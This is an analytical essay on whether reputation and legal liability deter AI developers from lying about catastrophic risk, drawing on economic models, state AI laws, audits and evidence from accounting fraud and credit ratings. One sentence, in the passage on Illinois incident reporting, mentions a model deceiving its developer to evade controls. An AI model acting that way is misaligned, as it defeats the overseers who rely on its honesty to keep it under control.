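Having several independent audiences encourages honest reporting if they suspect different things. Exaggerating danger may please regulators who fear recklessness, but it won't win the trust of investors who fear hype. The developer may still report a moderate level of danger even when that is inaccurate. If the audiences all suspect the same thing, having more of them gives the developer no reason to be more honest and only makes looking good more valuable.

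Competition among experts does not necessarily make their reports more honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that if experts have independent evidence and care about their standing relative to each other, each has the same incentives as an expert working alone. In a contest with one winner, the incentives differ because experts may try to stand out. Competition still gives the audience more reports to combine. If the audience has no view of its own and three experts who are each right 70% of the time report honestly and simultaneously, the majority is right 78% of the time.

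That advantage can disappear if they speak in turn. After two of them agree, the audience is 84% sure of the answer. The third then repeats that answer regardless of what she found, because contradicting it would probably make her look incompetent. Ottaviani and Sørensen model experts who speak one after another and find that this herding eventually stops the audience from learning, even though the audience could still be wrong. Outside evaluators of an AI model would therefore tell the public more if they submitted their findings before seeing each other's.

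Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, answer Morris more directly. In their model, the audience is unsure of both the advisor's ability and her integrity. An honest advisor who lies to avoid looking biased therefore risks looking incompetent when the facts come out. If advisors care enough about being hired again, there is an equilibrium in which both honest and biased advisors tell the truth.

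This weakens Morris's conclusion but doesn't remove the problem. When biased and unbiased advisors behave identically, the audience can't learn which is which, and a biased one may lie later when she has less to lose. Another equilibrium can exist even if advisors care a great deal about their careers. In Pavesi and Scotti's example, patients leave any doctor who recommends a treatment that doctors profit from, so an unbiased doctor never recommends it, even to patients who need it.

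Morris notes that an advisor who likes telling the truth would find it easier to set herself apart. A legal penalty could have a similar effect on an advisor who doesn't, provided it covers overstatement as well as understatement. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't distinguish between the two. But a court would have to establish what the developer knew, and a developer that slanted its report of an ambiguous result could often claim good faith.

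### How to tell distortion from honest uncertainty

A safety claim that turns out wrong may be an honest error. Ottaviani and Sørensen propose a statistical test for a set of reports whose outcomes are known:

**x = α₀ + α₁·m + α₂·y + α₃·s + error**

Here x is what happened, m is the public report expressed as a prediction, y is what everyone knew, and s is what only the speaker knew. If the report conveyed everything the speaker knew, s would add nothing to the prediction, so α₃ would be zero. In the model of experts who want to seem accurate, α₃ is above zero.

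Suppose a developer rates twenty models "low risk". If the models with worse internal test scores later caused more incidents, the developer left useful information out of its ratings. If the scores did not help predict which models caused more incidents, the ratings were as informative as the developer could make them. Outsiders seldom have the internal scores, but an investigator might find some of them in the unredacted safety documents that California requires developers to keep.

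A positive α₃ doesn't show the developer's motive, because it might have left information out for security reasons or on its lawyers' advice. An investigator would learn more by comparing what the developer told different audiences about the same result. If its confidential report to a regulator was more alarming than its public summary, uncertainty about the science can't explain the difference. It would also be evidence about motive if the developer's reports became milder after the press accused it of hype, even though its test results hadn't changed.

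Checking a developer's reports for consistent bias is a less reliable way to detect dishonesty. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, so a long run of errors on one side is suspicious. But a developer that sorts every model into one of two broad categories could be right on average and still withhold most of what it knows.

The timing of a report is another clue to its honesty. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models someone who wants to look good by a deadline and chooses when to release information. Early release allows more scrutiny, so people with something to hide wait longer. Data on US presidential scandals and stock-market listings support this prediction. Smirnov and Starkov cite research showing that analysts' earlier forecasts of company earnings are more informative, as Smirnov and Starkov's own model implies, although analysts copying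 one another could produce the same pattern. A safety report that appears just before a launch therefore deserves some suspicion, but a careful developer may also finish late because its tests took longer.

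## What happens when the truth comes out late, rarely or never

Ottaviani and Sørensen's test for withheld information works only on reports with known outcomes. Many safety claims have no outcome for years, and some never have one. In the inequality for when lying leaves the liar worse off, late or unlikely exposure weakens both reputation and legal liability as deterrents.

### When outsiders can check a claim

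| When the truth comes out | Example of a claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | "We ran this test before release" | The developer's own records, from the day of the claim |
| Late | "We will add this safeguard once a model reaches this level" | What the developer does when a model gets there, perhaps years later |
| Rarely | "The chance of a catastrophe is below one in a thousand a year" | A catastrophe, or far more catastrophes than the figure implies |
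| Never | The same claim about a model that the developer retires before anything goes wrong, or about a disaster that nobody survives to investigate | Nothing that outsiders will ever see |

A false claim in the first row is already false when the developer makes it, so outsiders could check it without waiting if they had access. Reputation works best here if the people who were deceived also find out. Fudenberg and colleagues mention Archibald Cox Jr of the investment bank First Boston, who broke a promise of high bonuses in the early 1990s. The staff knew as soon as they were paid, and many key people left for a rival, Merrill Lynch. A customer who reads that a developer tested its model has no comparable way to find out whether it did.

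A developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it before it falls due. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as in California, a large developer may revise its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Customers see a change of policy rather than a lie, and have to guess whether the developer ever meant the original promise.

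A developer's claim that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a thousand a year can be tested only against events, but internal documents could show immediately whether the developer believed it. If its staff had put the chance at one in fifty, the developer lied even if no catastrophe ever happens.

### What a quiet year shows

Suppose a developer claims that its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Outsiders think it equally likely that the claim is true and that the real figure is 2%. After a year without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is true as

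**0.5 × 0.999 / (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 50.5%**

The quiet year has barely changed anyone's estimate, because it was very likely either way. Ten quiet years would raise the probability to only about 55%, and reaching 90% would take 115. No AI model stays in use that long, and a new generation of models may carry a different risk, which makes much of the old record irrelevant.

A catastrophe would be far more informative, cutting the probability that the claim was true to about 5%. But by then the harm would have happened, and an honest but unlucky developer would find it very hard to persuade anyone that it had been honest.

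A developer that understates its risk is likely to go undetected for years if only a catastrophe could expose the lie. If the true risk is 2% a year, the chance of exposure within five years is about 10%. If the true risk is 0.2% a year and the developer claimed an even lower figure, the chance is about 1%.

### What delay does to the two penalties

In the running example, a lie earns the developer 10, trust is worth 3 a year, and δ is 0.9, so the developer loses trust worth 30 if the lie is exposed. The last column of the table shows the penalty that would make up any shortfall, assuming courts punish half of all exposed lies, each three years after exposure.

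| Chance of exposure (p) | Years until exposure (T) | Expected loss of trust | Legal penalty needed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 13.5 | None |
| 50% | 5 | 8.9 | 11 |
| 10% | 5 | 1.8 | 382 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.18 | 4,560 |
| 0% | Never | 0 | No penalty is large enough |

Delay alone is a moderate problem. If a lie has a 50% chance of being exposed, delaying exposure from one year to five makes the lie profitable, but a penalty about the size of the gain makes it unprofitable again. If exposure were certain, lost trust alone would deter the lie as long as the truth came out within about ten years.

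A low chance of exposure raises the penalty needed to deter lying much more. At a 10% chance, the penalty has to be 38 times the gain, or $38 billion for a lie that earned $1 billion. That is far beyond any maximum in the state AI laws, and many developers could not pay even a much smaller penalty. At a 1% chance, the penalty has to be 456 times the gain.

These figures assume the developer collects its gain once. If the false claim earned 10 at the start of each year until it was exposed in the fifth year, the total would be worth about 41 when the developer first lied, and the penalties would have to rise accordingly.

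These figures also depend on the developer still existing, and still needing trust, when the truth comes out. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it stops needing trust, because its owners sell it or because it gains a lead so decisive that customers have nowhere else to go. At a 10% chance of exposure after five years, the expected loss of trust falls from 1.8 to about 0.6, and the necessary penalty rises from 382 to about 439 if a court can still collect it. If the 10% is instead the annual chance that the developer closes and leaves nothing to collect, the necessary penalty rises to about 1,020.

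A developer's executives will put little weight on a loss five years away if they believe that they are about to win the race, or that they will have left before anyone finds out. This weakens deterrence even if those beliefs are wrong.

Neither reputation nor liability deters a lie when the resulting disaster would leave no customers to lose and no courts to impose a fine. Both terms in the inequality's bracket are then zero, even if everyone would have learned the truth. The developer also risks its own survival, but that may not restrain it much. If the company is worth 30 to its owners and a lie worth 10 adds one percentage point to the chance of such a disaster, the owners gain 10 from the lie and expect to lose only 0.3. They may also fear for their own lives, but the calculation still leaves out nearly everyone else the disaster would kill.

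If people know that nobody can ever check a claim, they have good reason to ignore it, which reduces the gain from lying, as in a babbling equilibrium. This scepticism limits deception, but it also makes honest estimates of extreme risks useless to outsiders. Investors or officials who take the estimates at face value can still be misled.

### Why reputations fade

A reputation may not last even if customers get evidence all the time. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) studied a long-lived company that deals with a series of customers who each buy once. The company is either committed, and always behaves in one fixed way, or normal, and does whatever earns it the most over time. Customers see only noisy signs of its behavior.

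In their example, translated into this setting, a developer can take care or cut corners. If a customer relies on the developer, the developer earns 2 by taking care and 3 by cutting corners. If the customer keeps a distance, the developer earns 0 by taking care and 1 by cutting corners. Cutting corners therefore always earns 1 more in the short run. The customer is better off relying on the developer if the developer takes care more than half the time.

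Suppose a bad sign appears 10% of the time when the developer takes care and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Customers are 99% sure that the developer is committed to taking care, and they expect a normal developer to cut corners half the time. One bad sign lowers their confidence only to 97.5%, so a normal developer loses almost nothing from a single lapse.

But the lapses add up. A developer that cuts corners half the time produces bad signs 25% of the time. If 25 of 100 signs are bad, customers' confidence that it is committed falls from 99% to about 1%.

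A normal developer can't keep its reputation by always taking care, either. If customers expected it to, they would expect both kinds of developer to behave identically and couldn't use a bad sign to tell which kind they had. A bad sign wouldn't lower their trust, so the developer would cut corners. Cripps and colleagues prove that customers almost surely learn in the end that a normal company is normal, if its reputation is for behavior that wouldn't be an equilibrium in a one-time dealing with a customer who knew its type.

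This result depends on the noise. If customers could see every lapse, a single one would reveal that a developer is normal, and fear of being revealed could keep it careful forever.

Customers can still benefit from repeated dealings. At the start, a patient developer can earn nearly 2 per period because customers think it may be committed. Once they learn that it is normal, they can still threaten to keep their distance after bad signs. With the error rates above, a patient developer can average anything from 1 to about 1.67 under Cripps and colleagues' formula.

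Their theorem also suggests that one way to make a reputation last is for customers to keep wondering whether the company has changed, for example because it has new managers or owners. Recent signs then continue to matter, however long the earlier record is. Cripps and colleagues recommend building this renewed uncertainty into models of long-run reputation.

The other is to change the developer's incentives in a single dealing. If cutting corners brought an expected legal penalty above 1, taking care would be the developer's best choice whatever customers believed. The theorem would then no longer apply, and the law would do more than add to the loss of trust.

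Customers learn how risky a developer is faster when the evidence they see is more informative. A developer with frequent security lapses might lose its reputation within a few years. If customers can see only whether a catastrophe happened each year, learning takes about as long as in the calculation above, and the company could close before they discover that its reputation for low risk is false.

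### Deadlines for lawsuits

The legal penalty also disappears if the deadline for suing passes before the truth comes out. For a false statement in a prospectus, the U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications* and the section after it set two deadlines. Investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood or should have discovered it. They must also sue within three years of the offering, or within three years of the sale if the claim is against whoever sold them the shares by means of the prospectus, whenever they discover the falsehood.

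The US Supreme Court has enforced the outer limit strictly. According to Justia's summary of *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. ANZ Securities, Inc.* (2017), the three-year limit in that case ran from the offering, not from discovery, and courts can't extend it for fairness.

| Type of suit | Deadline linked to discovery | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| False prospectus | 1 year after discovery | 3 years after the offering or the sale, depending on the type of claim |
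| Securities fraud (private suits) | 2 years after discovery | 5 years after the violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | 4 years after the claim "accrues", which can be when a reasonable person would have discovered it | None in the statute's time-limit section |

The U.S. Code's *Time limitations on the commencement of civil actions* (2010) sets a two-year and a five-year limit on fraud suits, and whichever expires first applies. The SEC, the US securities regulator, notes in a brief that lower courts also counted the two years from when investors should have discovered the fraud. The law firm Proskauer concludes in *Supreme Court Holds That Securities Law Statutes of Repose Are Not Subject* that the Supreme Court's ruling probably makes the five-year limit as rigid as the one the Court ruled on.

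California's rule is more favorable to victims of a well-hidden lie. The state's *Business and Professions Code Section 17208* (2023) allows four years to sue from when the claim accrues. The California Supreme Court's *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions, Inc* (2013) describes a rule that delays accrual until a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position would have known the relevant facts. The law firm Seyfarth reads the decision as allowing that rule, and a similar one for fraudulent concealment, in unfair-competition suits. California sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition law, and the Los Angeles Times reported the suit four months after the attack on Hugging Face, so the facts came out quickly in that case.

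In the running example, the truth comes out after five years. A prospectus suit would then be two years too late, and a securities-fraud suit would have to be filed that same day. The assumption in the table of penalties that a court could still punish half of the exposed lies was therefore generous to the law.

Suppose instead that a false prospectus has a 10% chance of exposure in each year that it remains undiscovered. The chance of exposure is then 65% within ten years but only 27% within three. Until 1934, the outer limit for prospectus suits was ten years. Shortening it to three would remove the threat of this kind of suit in more than half of the cases where the truth comes out within ten years.

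Longer time limits would require companies to defend old statements after witnesses had left and memories had faded. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring companies to keep evidence for longer. Illinois and California require developers to keep the unredacted versions of published safety documents for only five years, so a developer could lawfully destroy the proof that it had lied about a rare risk before anyone had reason to ask for it.

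### Bringing exposure forward

If a court can punish false statements about the process behind a risk estimate, it doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe to act. California, New York and Illinois prohibit materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a developer says a model is low-risk because it passed five tests, investigators can check whether the developer ran all five and what the results were.

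This approach depends on the developer's process being sound. A developer could run five tests too weak to detect anything dangerous and describe them truthfully, and the court would have no lie to punish. Laws on process therefore deter fabrication better than they deter poor science.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest frontier AI developers. The requirement applies from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

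Each year, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and disclosure. That section includes the ban on false statements, so the audit should cover the truth of safety claims as well as the paperwork. The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings, so that both customers and the state can react.

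Such an audit could deter a lie even if it often failed to find it. If it gives a fresh 25% chance of exposing the lie each year, starting a year from now, the expected loss of trust is

**30 × (0.25 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 20.8**

which is about twice the gain of 10. Even a fresh chance of 5.6% a year would be enough. But if the auditor misses the lie because of a blind spot that never changes, later audits add nothing. A single 25% chance after one year costs the liar only 6.75. Changing auditors or methods may therefore deter more than repeating the same inspection.

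The developer chooses and pays its auditor, which could discourage tough findings. The act forbids either to have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. A developer could still favor auditors with a reputation for leniency. It can also require auditors to read documents on its premises and limit the notes they take, which protects secrets but may make thorough checking harder. Brundage and colleagues' warning that only the most intrusive audits could rule out serious deception also applies here.

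An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access, could see tests as they happen. The main benefit would be noticing things that an annual visitor would miss, such as a bad result that the developer discarded before writing its report. Speed would matter less. If exposure is certain, moving it from one year after the lie to one month after raises the loss of trust only from 27 to about 29.7. But an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill for access may be reluctant to use what they see, and one who can't publish or report to a regulator exposes nothing to outsiders.

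Employees work inside the company, so they can report problems that outsiders may not see. The Illinois act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. In California, employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

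Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a lie that many people know about. If 20 employees know the truth and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. If only three know, it is about 9%. Faking a whole security program would require many people to stay silent, but two executives could agree to publish a lower risk estimate than the one they believe. Staff who aren't covered by whistleblower protections may also know something but be less willing to report it.

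Incident reports could make up for the lack of evidence about catastrophes. Suppose lesser incidents are 20 times as common as catastrophes, occurring in 2% of years if the developer's claim is true and 40% if it is false. Five years without a lesser incident would raise confidence in the claim from 50% to about 92%, whereas five years without a catastrophe would raise it only to about 52%. This assumes that outsiders know how the two are related and that the developer reports the lesser incidents.

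The Illinois act would not cover many of these near misses. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the items on theft of a model's weights and loss of control apply only if death or injury results. One other item covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If thieves stole an unprotected model and had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer might not have to report the theft.

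The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state's annual summary must be anonymous. The reports can help an Attorney General build a case, but customers may never learn which developer had the incidents. This confidentiality protects sensitive information and may make developers more willing to report, though it also means the reports alone have little effect on a developer's reputation.

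Regulators could rely less on future fines by requiring a bond. The developer would deposit money when it made a claim, lose it if the claim was exposed as false, and otherwise get it back. With a 10% chance of exposure after five years, a forfeit of 139 would deter the lie, whereas a fine would have to be 382, because the loss of the bond would be automatic and immediate. The money would also remain available if the owners had closed the company and taken out its other assets. If the company had gone bankrupt, however, forfeiting the bond might hurt its creditors more than the people who lied.

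The bond would be expensive for honest developers. If the deposit earned 4% a year, a developer would have to put up about 115 now for it to grow to 139 in five years. That future 139 is worth only about 82 today to a company with a δ of 0.9, so the bond costs it about 32, three times the gain the bond is meant to cancel. Bonds make more sense for promises with a fixed date and a clear test, where exposure is likely.

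Compulsory insurance could give insurers a financial reason to check a developer's safety claims right away. On a $1 billion policy, the expected payout is $1 million a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, and $20 million if it is 2%. An insurer that believed a false claim of 0.1% would charge far too little, so it could justify spending several million dollars on an inspection. If it found weak safeguards and charged more, the developer would pay for them even if nobody proved it had lied.

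But insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes to use in estimating the odds. A very large disaster could exceed what they can pay, and a developer with generous cover may take less care if the insurer doesn't monitor it. Insurance and bonds are also worthless if the disaster destroys the institutions meant to pay out. In that case, penalties have to come before the disaster, while the developer and the institutions that can punish it still exist.

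### Whether small truths vouch for large claims

Customers can check some claims often, such as how frequently a model goes offline or how many accounts the developer closed for misuse. A developer's accuracy on hundreds of these claims would be a good reason to believe its estimate of a rare catastrophe if honesty were a fixed trait that applied to everything. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that their honest firm keeps its word in every period, so their model can't show that a real firm would.

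A developer with no scruples could produce the same record. If it tells a small lie that earns 1 and is certain to come out after a year, it loses trust worth 27. If it tells a large lie that earns 10 and has a 1% chance of exposure after five years, its expected loss is only 0.18. It therefore tells the truth about small matters and lies about the large one, though unlike Sobel's enemy it never planned to betray anyone.

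Suppose half of developers are always honest, 30% are habitual liars who misstate one small claim in ten, and 20% lie only about rare, large risks. After a developer has made 50 small claims that proved true, outsiders can practically rule out that it is a habitual liar. The probability that it is always honest rises from 50% to 71%. Thousands of additional true small claims would leave it at about 71%, because a developer that lies only about rare, large risks would make them too.

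However, small claims can provide evidence of competence. If a developer correctly predicts how many minor safeguard failures it will have each month, its methods for measuring them probably work. Estimating the risk of catastrophe requires further steps, such as estimating how often a minor failure becomes a serious one. If there are three such steps and each could be wrong by a factor of three, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 27 even if the monthly predictions were perfect.

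Auditors can make the small claims more informative by choosing what to check after the developer has made all its claims. The developer then can't reserve its honesty for the claims it expects somebody to check. For a claim about a rare risk, the auditor would check the evidence behind the estimate instead of waiting for the outcome. Auditors should examine the largest claims much more often than the small ones. If they examine one claim in five, whatever its size, and expose every lie among those claims a year after it was told, a liar expects to lose trust worth 5.4. That deters a lie worth 1 but not a lie worth 10. Deterring the larger lie takes at least a 37% chance of exposure.

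## How large the two penalties have been for companies and rating agencies

In the running example, an exposed liar is assumed to lose trust worth three times what the lie earned. Researchers have estimated real ratios from the share prices of companies that authorities caught. Companies that falsified their accounts lost reputation worth almost three times the amount by which the lie had inflated their value. For pollution and other harms to strangers, the reputational loss was close to zero.

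The researchers use event studies. They take the days on which news of the misconduct came out and compare the company's share price with what it would probably have been without the news, judging by the rest of the market. If the shares fall 8% on a day when the market falls 1%, the news accounts for a loss of about 7%, or about 70 for a company worth 1,000.

Investors have several reasons to mark the shares down, so the researchers subtract the ones they can put a price on:

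**lost reputation = fall in market value − fines and settlements − correction of false information**

Suppose the company later pays 10 in fines and settlements, its accounts had overstated its assets by 10, and investors in its industry pay 1.5 for each unit of assets. The shares were then overpriced by 15 and would have fallen by that much even if nobody thought worse of the company. The remaining 45 counts as lost reputation, meaning the sales, credit and contracts that investors expect the company to lose or to get on worse terms.

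### False accounts in the United States

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 cases that US authorities brought over false accounts and poor accounting controls from 1978 to 2002. News of a case usually came in stages: a first warning, such as the company's own admission, then an investigation, charges and shareholder lawsuits. The 384 companies with full data lost an average of 38% of their market value over the days when this news came out, taken together.

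| Part of the loss | Total for 384 companies | Share of the loss | Per dollar of inflated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and shareholder settlements | $13.6 billion | 8.9% | $0.36 |
| Correction of false accounts | $37.4 billion | 24.5% | $1.00 |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% | $2.71 |

Legal penalties were small. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies, and the median fine was $890,000. If a company could keep every dollar by which it inflated its value, for instance by selling shares at the inflated price, a legal penalty of 36 cents per dollar would not deter it even if exposure were certain. With lost reputation added, and ignoring delay, the company would lose money on average by lying if the chance of exposure were above about a third.

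Nobody knows whether the chance of getting caught was that high. The authorities brought cases against about 0.3% of listed companies a year. Karpoff and colleagues compare their 585 cases with the 1,455 companies that corrected their accounts over the same period. This comparison would put the chance at about 40%, or 80% if half the corrections were innocent. But companies whose lies never came out are in neither count, so the true figure could be much lower.

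The study also can't show what effect reputation would have without the law, because every company in it faced a federal case. The largest fall, 25% on average, came with the first warning. More than half of those warnings were the companies' own disclosures of irregularities, and some companies might have stayed quiet if federal law hadn't already required them to keep accurate books.

Reputational losses tended to make up a larger share of the total loss for companies that spent money on research, and for those whose intangible assets exceeded a quarter of total assets. Karpoff and colleagues think such companies depend more on unwritten understandings with customers and suppliers. AI developers spend heavily on research, so reputation may also make up a larger share of their losses, though the statistical evidence for the pattern is fairly weak.

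The main objection to the method is that it measures lost reputation as whatever remains after the other losses are subtracted, so any error in those estimates changes the result. Karpoff and colleagues' figure includes the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new controls, neither of which is a loss of trust. News of false accounts may also reveal that a company was failing anyway, and about a third of the companies in the sample filed for bankruptcy. But among the 194 companies that survived, reputation made up an even larger share of the loss, 73%. The correction for false accounts would have to be 3.7 times the estimate before nothing was left for reputation. It is therefore fairly certain that these companies lost more through reputation than through the courts, though the estimate that they lost seven and a half times as much is much less certain.

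### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, raise a different objection. The average American case lasted more than four years, so adding up price changes on a series of dates can pick up unrelated news and miss information that leaked out between those dates.

Armour and colleagues had a cleaner test in Britain. During the period they studied, the Financial Services Authority (then the UK's financial regulator) and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only after finishing it and setting the penalty. Shareholder lawsuits hardly existed, so investors learned the whole legal cost at once from the announcement. Of 341 announcements between 2001 and January 2011, Armour and colleagues kept the 40 that concerned listed companies, stated the full penalty, and came without earlier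 leaks or other news that might have moved the shares.

The companies lost an average of 1.7% of their market value over three days, after adjusting for market movements. Fines averaged 0.15% of value and compensation 0.12%, which leaves 1.4% for reputation. The reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, or five times fines and compensation together, but it differed sharply between groups of cases.

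| Average, as a share of company value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to others (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Effect left for reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The first group of cases includes selling people unsuitable financial products, misleading advertisements, and late announcements to investors. The second includes weak checks against money laundering and trading designed to move another company's share price. In the second group, neither the share price figure nor the reputation figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, although 14 cases are too few to rule out a modest loss.

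Armour and colleagues tested whether the losses occurred only because investors expected the companies to earn less once they had to stop the misconduct. They compared practices that clearly brought in money, such as misleading advertisements, with those that didn't, such as failing to protect customers' data, and found no significant difference in the losses.

A reputational loss of 1.4% is also far below the American figure, which was about a quarter of a company's value. The American cases all involved accounts and internal controls, and many of the companies collapsed. Armour and colleagues mention a study of a large sample of corporate lawsuits (Haslem, Hutton and Smith, 2015) that also found smaller losses than earlier research, perhaps because it included less serious cases. The American ratios probably describe major frauds better than ordinary misstatements.

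Pollution provides a larger sample of harm to strangers. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when news of a violation came out, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 but had fines for only 148 of them, so the comparison depends on less than a third of the cases. Still, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis on the original data and on more recent cases, and found no significant reputational penalty in either.

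Nearly all the punishment of polluters therefore came from legal penalties, which may not have risen in proportion to company size. An earlier working paper by Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, found no significant relationship between a company's size and the penalties it paid.

The British figures can be applied roughly to AI. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion gains $1 billion from a false safety claim. If the claim wronged its customers and its shares fell by 2.62%, it would lose $13.1 billion, so the lie would pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 8%. If the claim endangered only strangers, the developer would lose no trust, and a fine of 0.19% of its value would cost it $950 million, so it would still profit even if exposure were certain. The real loss in the first case might be smaller, because the average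 company Armour and colleagues studied was worth about £23 billion, and in most of their estimates larger companies lost a smaller share of their value.

Customers may benefit when a company puts strangers at risk. A polluter that skips its filters can charge less, and a developer that skips safety tests can release a better model sooner. Armour and colleagues conclude in a VoxEU article that regulators should penalize harm to third parties much more heavily than harm to customers and investors. They note that banks have since faced far larger sanctions for misconduct in currency markets and over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

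The same false claim can belong to either category, depending on whether the developer made it to customers and investors or only to officials and the public. The British study classified cases by who was harmed, and few of its third-party cases were about a public lie, so it does not directly measure how customers would react to one.

### Credit ratings before the financial crisis

Share prices show how much a company loses when a lie is exposed, but they provide little evidence about lies that come out late. Credit ratings are more like safety claims in this respect. A rating agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's grades how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower pays for the grade. Defaults on highly rated debt are rare, so an agency may give overly generous ratings for years before anyone notices.

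Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top grades to many securities backed by bundles of risky mortgages, and large numbers of these securities later failed. Critics accused the agencies of deliberate laxity, and the agencies replied that they would never risk their reputations that way. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, tested that defense in a formal model and found that it holds only if enough of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products.

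A simplified example shows why. Suppose an agency earns 1 a year from rating ordinary corporate bonds, and each year an issuer also asks it to rate one complex product. The issuer can't sell the product without a high rating, so it pays 1 for a high rating and nothing for a low one. Half of these products are bad, and a bad one has a 10% chance of defaulting within a year. If a highly rated product defaults, investors stop trusting the agency and it loses all its income.

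With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, an honest agency's future income is worth 9 × (1 + 0.5) = 13.5. A false rating earns 1 and costs 1.35 on average, so the agency stays honest. If the fee for complex products rises to 3, the gain from a false rating triples, but the expected loss rises only to 0.1 × 9 × (1 + 1.5) = 2.25 because the bond business hasn't grown, so the agency lies. On these numbers, the agency is honest only if ordinary bonds would bring in at least 55% of an honest agency's income.

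Mathis and colleagues find that once complex products dominate, a rating agency is sometimes too lax whatever its reputation, and always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. The speaker in Mathevet and colleagues' paper does the same when its credibility is highest.

Confidence then moves in cycles. Suppose investors think an agency is equally likely to be honest or to rate everything highly. Suppose also that good products never default, while each product a lax agency rates highly has a 5% chance of defaulting. After 50 highly rated products without a default, investors are 93% sure that the agency is honest, and they buy on easier terms. A single default reduces that figure to zero, and the market for complex products collapses. Trust can build again only if investors think the agency has changed, perhaps because it has new managers.

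As evidence, Mathis and colleagues show that the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA, their top grade, rose over eight years, other things being equal. Growing laxity would produce this rise, but honest error could too, if every agency had underestimated how likely mortgages in different regions were to default together.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the strength of reputation also depends on the state of the economy. The factors they say determine the value of a rating agency's reputation include fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. In a boom, fees are high and defaults are few, so lying is more profitable and less likely to be discovered. Investment in AI has been booming, and developers may face similar incentives.

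### What more liability did to ratings

In July 2010, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which made rating agencies easier to sue. The agencies had long argued successfully that ratings were opinions protected as free speech, so a plaintiff had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Under the act, a plaintiff could proceed by showing that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The act also made it easier for the SEC, the US securities regulator, to penalize the agencies.

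Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings issued from 2006 until the act passed with those issued from July 2010 to May 2012. If liability had made the agencies more careful, ratings should have become more accurate and investors should have reacted to them more strongly. But liability might have made the agencies afraid of looking generous, because nobody sues over a rating that proves too low. Ratings would then fall whatever the analysts believed, and investors would learn to discount downgrades, much as in Morris's model of advisors who fear looking biased.

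The results fit the second account. Dimitrov and colleagues looked separately at industries where Fitch, the third large agency, had little business. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future profit to protect in those industries, and so more reason to worry about their reputations.

| Change after the act | All industries | Industries where Fitch's share was lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
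| Odds of a "false warning" | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Fall in bond price after a downgrade | Smaller by 0.37 points | Smaller by 1.08 points |
| Fall in share price after a downgrade | Smaller by 1.21 points | Smaller by 2.98 points |

If 30% of comparable bonds had been below investment grade before the act, the first figure implies that about 34% were afterward. The average fall in share price after a downgrade shrank from 2.5% to 1.2%, while the bond market's reaction to upgrades stayed the same.

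The "false warnings" are weaker evidence than they seem. Dimitrov and colleagues count one whenever a bond with a low rating doesn't default within a year. A bond with a 5% chance of defaulting in that year deserves a low rating, but 19 times out of 20 it would count as a false warning. Lowering ratings therefore produces more false warnings almost automatically. The muted reaction to downgrades is better evidence that ratings had become less informative, although investors may also have expected more of the downgrades.

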